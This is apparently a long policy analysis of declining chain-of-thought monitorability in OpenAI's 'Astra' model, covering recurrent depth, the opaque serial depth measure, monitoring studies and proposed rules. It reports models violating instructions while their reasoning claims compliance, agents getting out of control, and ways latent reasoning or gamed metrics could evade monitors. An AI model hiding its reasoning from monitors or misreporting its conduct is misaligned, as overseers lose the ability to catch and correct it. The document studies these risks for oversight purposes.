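Two days before the announcement, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model process the same text several times internally before writing anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains that an ordinary Transformer passes information through each layer once, writes a piece of text, and then starts again. With recurrent depth, a block of layers sends its output back to its own input and runs again. The intermediate results are numbers that people can't read.

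For example, a model with 100 layers might run a block of 30 of them three times instead of once. It would then complete 160 layers' worth of calculation before writing its next piece of text, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kahn cites studies in which such designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Greenblatt thought it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The critics feared that OpenAI would increase the number of loops in later models, or that competitors would copy the technique and go further, until models did nearly all their reasoning in numbers. Few of them thought Astra itself was unreadable.

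Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's current models, Astra included, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long analysis that collects the reactions. Depth here means the longest sequence of calculations a model can complete before it has to write something. If GPT-4 could complete 100 steps, Astra could complete at most 200, whereas a model with unlimited loops could complete thousands. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true. After the reply, he called the smaller increase "great news" but urged companies not to increase depth any further.

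Pachocki's figure is evidence against the most frightening version of the story. An ordinary model with twice as many layers would have a similar depth, and nobody would have said it crossed a red line. But the figure is a limit only on how many silent steps Astra can take. A better-trained model can do more with each step, and the institute's maths results suggest that Astra does much more per step than Sol.

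### Disagreement over the cause

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to rising capability. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 joint paper at the UK institute and now works for OpenAI, wrote that the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in design or direct training on the reasoning. In the slightly more cautious system card, the company says it is "quite confident" that design changes didn't cause the rise in controllability. It found that this rise correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, but says its investigation isn't finished.

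Pachocki concluded that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. First, models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of that activity, which makes it difficult to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, more training on text has made them much more capable before they write any reasoning.

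*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The drop was much larger than earlier trends suggested. OpenAI had also found in March that reinforcement learning made one small model much less able to control its reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during the same kind of training. Recurrent depth, the training data or accidental pressure on the reasoning may therefore also have contributed. Anthropic has disclosed accidentally applying such pressure to its own models.

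The doubts are reasonable, but they don't identify another cause. The best test would be to train two models that differ only in recurrent depth and compare their monitorability. That would be very expensive at Astra's scale, but OpenAI could try it with smaller models.

A later experiment shows that flawed training can make reasoning misleading even if the design stays the same. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the models earned their reward by exceeding it. They learned to write answers up to three times too long while still discussing in their reasoning how to stay within the limit. Across the three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning detected only 18% of violations on average.

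Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model work out from the training record what the reward actually favoured, and added its description to the instructions. The trained models then discussed the real goal in their reasoning, and monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 percentage points on one measure and 42 on another. The experiment used deliberately wrong rewards and isn't direct evidence about Astra. But developers can't check every reward in a large training run, and a company in a hurry will presumably check fewer.

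If OpenAI is right about the cause, competition could make models less readable without any company deciding to sacrifice readability. In the earlier game, each lender chooses whether to keep giving explanations, whereas here laboratories would compete to build more capable models, which would need to write down less of their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this the worst case, because a side effect of progress is much harder to correct than a mistake in training.

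### Whether latent reasoning is always harder to monitor

Critics of recurrent depth generally assume that oversight gets worse as reasoning moves out of text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this by comparing small models that reasoned in writing, reasoned in internal numbers, or answered directly. They gave each model a question with the correct answer included as a hint, and tried to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer.

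The most consistently successful monitor was a probe, a simple program trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal numbers rather than read its text. It worked well on all the types of model. On maths problems, a monitor that read the written reasoning could do equally well, because copying often left a visible mismatch between the steps and the answer. For example, if the steps lead to 45 and the model answers 60, the answer must have come from somewhere else. Written reasoning was less helpful on everyday knowledge questions, since many arguments can support the same answer.

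Ferreira and colleagues concluded that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more. This is encouraging, but their models had only about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of the one behaviour it was meant to detect, and it became less reliable when the researchers switched to a different set of knowledge questions. A person reading a chain of thought can notice something they weren't looking for, as the Hugging Face investigators needed to do.

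Probes would also leave outsiders worse off. A company can fairly easily show an investigator a page of reasoning, but to use a probe she needs access to the model's internals, which companies guard even more closely. Developers might therefore still be able to read at least part of a model's latent reasoning, while anyone else would find it almost impossible to check.

### Rival models and the pressure to follow

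OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November, so they can't show whether the decline has continued. Comparisons with other companies are also limited. OpenAI's December 2025 tests could include only rival models whose full reasoning was available. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic's Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did, and Astra has now caught up. If so, Astra may be less of an outlier in the industry than among OpenAI's own models. The UK institute's chart of what models can do without written reasoning left out Claude and Google's Gemini.

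OpenAI's staff think competition could make matters worse. Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", in which other companies would abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, also warned of "races to the bottom", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

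Companies would have commercial reasons to do so. Kahn reports that business customers have complained about their AI bills, which gives developers a motive to use designs that need less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to distill, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying theirs. But Kahn presents these as advantages of the technique and doesn't show that they were why OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI also says that it limited recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning readable, so it apparently gave up some possible savings.

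A developer has a stronger interest in readable reasoning than a lender has in explaining a refusal. The lender's explanation mainly helps the customer, while OpenAI uses its models' reasoning to find out what went wrong in training and to catch agents that exceed their instructions. Pachocki expects progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, which would give every serious competitor a reason to protect that confidence. But a company keeps all the savings from a cheaper, less readable model and bears only part of the harm if it misses a problem. Hugging Face, for example, was among the victims when OpenAI's agents got out of control in July.

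## Proposals to keep frontier models readable

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice. In a January 2026 issue brief, the Forum advised developers to prefer designs that can reason at length only by writing their reasoning down. It recommended doing so until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal numbers directly, can reveal about as much as the written reasoning does.

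The brief also repeats much of the 2025 joint paper's advice on testing and training, but it comes from an organisation that represents the companies rather than from researchers writing as individuals. The advice is still not binding, and the brief provides for no outside checks.

The advice on designs begins with "all else equal", which makes it very weak. Developers consider designs that hide reasoning because those designs have other advantages, such as needing less computing power. The brief suggests that a company might turn down a change that made its model slightly more capable but much harder to read. That is an easy case, and the brief gives no guidance on a change that halves the cost of running a model but makes its reasoning a little harder to follow. The Forum also accepts that other considerations may override its advice, and warns that "technical and commercial pressures"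 could end developers' ability to read their models' reasoning.

### Opaque serial depth

A developer that wants to follow the Forum's advice needs a way to measure how much reasoning a design can hide. Counting layers works poorly because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the longest sequence of computational steps that a model can complete without producing something people can read.

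A step is one simple operation on one or two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other count as a single step, because a computer could do them at the same time. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two totals.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the products. The units in the two layers then replace any negative result with zero.

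| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Suppose a model runs this network five times. If it writes a readable word after each run and starts the next run from that word, its opaque serial depth is 9. If it instead feeds its internal numbers into the next run, the depth is 45. Both versions do 45 steps of work, but an observer of the second can't read anything until the end.

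Real models are much deeper. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits because there may be a shorter way to arrange the same calculation.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition of a step. They give a rough formula for an ordinary model:

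depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each piece of text) and S is the maximum number of pieces of text it can process at once. A model with 100 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum of about a million pieces of text has a depth of 100 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 8,500.

| Change to the model | Approximate depth |
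|---|---|
| None | 8,500 |
| Double the width | 8,900 |
| Run 30 of the 100 layers three times instead of once | 13,600 |
| Take 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numbers before writing anything | 8,500,000 |

Making an ordinary model bigger hardly changes its depth, but moving its reasoning out of text can increase the depth a thousandfold. Depth also has a practical advantage over tests of monitorability, because a company can calculate it from a design before paying to train the model, when abandoning the design costs little.

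The result depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, and the developer hasn't added symbols with no human meaning or retrained the model to treat the words as something else. Without the last condition, a company could have a model translate its internal numbers into words and back again, and report a low depth even though the words meant nothing to a reader.

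### Redwood Research's proposal

On 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asked AI companies to do three things.

First, they would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, using opaque serial depth or an equally informative measure. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include prototypes used only for research, because a company might develop a much less readable model long before it sells one.

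An outside organisation would verify the figures without having to see the designs. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees could be enough, along with a way for employees to tell the verifier if the company has lied. This protects trade secrets but provides weaker evidence, because the verifier can discover a false figure only if somebody who knows the truth is willing to reveal it.

Second, companies would publish their evidence on how monitorable their models are and how this varies with design and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, perhaps every six months. These reviews would examine whether the text a model writes is useful to a monitor, since a low depth shows only that the model can't do much reasoning without writing it down.

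Third, each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. The policy would identify designs that could hide much more reasoning and state what evidence would convince the company that such a design was acceptable. Redwood would also like companies to disclose roughly how much of their research goes into these designs.

The proposal has no legal force and sets no maximum depth. A company could announce that it would always choose performance, report a depth in the millions and still comply fully. But its customers, employees and the government would know what it was doing, and could object before its rivals followed.

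Redwood admits that companies would have to share some intellectual property. They would also have to pay for the reviews and spend staff time on them. But the proposal would not make models slower or more expensive to run, so it would burden companies much less than a ban on recurrent designs.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

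1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed.

Neither Mascellino's account nor webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the accord, mentions readable reasoning. A company could meet the first commitment by reading its models' reasoning, by watching only their actions, or by training probes on their internal numbers.

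Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball (2026) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves".

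The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

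The listed commitments don't mention readable reasoning either, but the January standards could include it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies haven't yet defined the "critical areas" their controls must monitor. Faisal also says the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, which has already advised developers to keep reasoning in writing.

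The content of the standards will matter a great deal, because the auditors' job is to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If a company's standard requires it to monitor the reasoning of any model that can operate other software, an auditor could ask whether the reasoning still reveals enough for the monitor to work. If the standard requires monitoring only of the model's actions, a model that reasons entirely in numbers could pass the same audit.

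### A standards body modelled on financial regulation

The largest companies are also discussing setting up a shared regulator. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release.

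The proposed AI standards body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. FINRA's power depends on the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the SEC supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. An AI standards body without similar backing would be much weaker, because a company could leave as soon as a rule became expensive.

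With legal backing, such a body could require every American developer to report opaque serial depth or keep it below a limit. Hassabis's proposal concerns tests before release, and news reports of it mention no rule on readable reasoning. Tests at that stage would also come late to influence a model's design, since the company would already have paid to train it.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to letting the largest companies write them. His objection could apply to a limit on recurrent designs. These designs save computing power, which is especially valuable to companies with little of it, so the limit could hurt a small developer more than the large ones that had agreed to it.

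### State, European and federal rules

Several governments have gone further than the accord and made disclosure compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025.

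| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar large developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
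| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Document the model's design; for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Developers of the most advanced systems | Take part in federal testing before deployment; supply code, weights and design details on request | At least $1 million a day |

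SB 53 requires general disclosure but doesn't require developers to keep models' reasoning legible. Its closest provision is the definition of a critical incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers are more likely to notice such deception if they can read the model's reasoning, but the law may give them an incentive not to preserve that ability, because they can't report incidents they don't detect.

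New York's law is similar and doesn't require readable reasoning either. California's law may still change in practice as the state decides how to apply it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that those decisions will affect AI policy well beyond California.

The European rules come closest to requiring models to be readable. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought only as an example of an emerging way to reduce risk, so developers can choose other measures. The Act requires developers to document a model's architecture and give that information to the EU's AI Office on request. The office could therefore find out whether a model used recurrent depth, and might be able to estimate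 its opaque serial depth, but the public would not see the documents.

The federal bill would give US officials similar information about a model's design, but it doesn't set a standard for readable reasoning. Its prospects are uncertain. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over AI at the end of September 2026, and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### Trade secrets, antitrust and foreign rivals

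A depth figure alone reveals little. A competitor that learned a model's depth was 12,000 wouldn't know how its layers worked or what data it was trained on. Figures for unreleased prototypes are more sensitive. If a company's highest depth rose from 12,000 to two million in six months, its rivals would learn that it had found a form of latent reasoning worth scaling up. They might then hurry to develop their own, so the disclosure could help start a race it was meant to discourage.

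Companies seem less worried about letting outsiders in to verify the figures. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators with that access could check a depth figure far more reliably than through interviews.

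Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to a joint limit than to reporting. US law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. If three companies agreed to avoid a design that halved the cost of running a model, their customers could argue that they had conspired to keep prices high. A company that publishes its own figures and policy makes no such agreement. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This is plausible for tests and disclosure, but less so for a shared ban on a cheaper design.

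An American limit on depth wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and ABC News lists global competition and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China among the obstacles to slowing AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a series of increasingly difficult agreements with rival governments, none of which, as reported, covers readable reasoning. They would start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, go on to testing before release, and end with a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

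Reporting a model's depth doesn't make the model less capable, so it gives foreign rivals little advantage beyond what they learn from the figures. American companies are more secretive than Chinese developers, who publish the weights and designs of many of their best models, which lets anyone calculate the depth. Sheffield and colleagues did this for Kimi-K3 and found it unusually deep for its number of layers. They consider the design change responsible "somewhat concerning". They couldn't calculate the depth of the leading American models, whose designs are secret.

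### A number that companies could game

If a regulator set a limit on opaque serial depth, companies would have good reason to look for favourable ways to calculate it. The most important choice is what to count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a whole passage at once and then revises it in up to 48 rounds. If the unfinished drafts count as readable, its depth is only about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If they don't, its depth is up to about 48 times as large. A company could therefore pass or fail the same limit depending on who decided whether the drafts were readable.

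Reported depth also depends on how it is calculated. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher than careful calculation by hand, so two companies could report different depths for identical models. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way. Such a figure can still mislead, depending on which model is used for comparison. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but if the models just before Astra were shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

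The measure also has gaps that a company could exploit without breaking any rule. Depth does not reflect the effects of ordinary training, so a model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish would have the same depth as one that wrote clear English. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this so that companies could calculate depth before training. The measure can also understate the danger when several models exchange internal numbers instead of text. In other cases, it can overstate the danger. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth mainly because it does long chains of very small calculations, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

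These problems are much worse for a legal limit on depth than for a reporting requirement. A company that only has to publish its model's depth gains less from choosing a calculation that makes the figure look low, especially if it must also publish the method. Redwood's proposal also asks for evidence on monitorability, which helps catch what the depth figure misses, because a model with low depth but useless reasoning should do badly in an outside review.

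### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks readable reasoning is too fragile a basis for safety. The fall in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra supports this view. A rule preserving written reasoning might also give companies and regulators false confidence in a method that was getting worse every year. Researchers' time might be better spent on methods that work whether or not a model writes anything.

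The Frontier Model Forum agrees that reading a model's written reasoning is a fragile safeguard and that developers shouldn't rely on it alone, but it concludes that the safeguard is worth keeping until a replacement works. In January 2026, the Forum judged that interpretability methods did not yet offer the same insight. Probes have since succeeded on very small models, but nobody has shown that they work as well as written reasoning on a frontier model. A company that gave up written reasoning now would lose a method that has already helped investigators.

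This reply is convincing if preserving readability costs little, but less so if a company must give up large savings every year to protect reasoning that reveals less and less. The Forum's advice lets each developer judge when a replacement is good enough, and a developer under commercial pressure is likely to reach that judgment early.

Redwood's third request would help by making companies state their standard of evidence before they have a new design to defend. For example, a company could commit to keeping written reasoning until a monitor that used only internal numbers caught at least as much misbehaviour as one that read the text. The test would include kinds of misbehaviour that the first monitor hadn't been trained to find.
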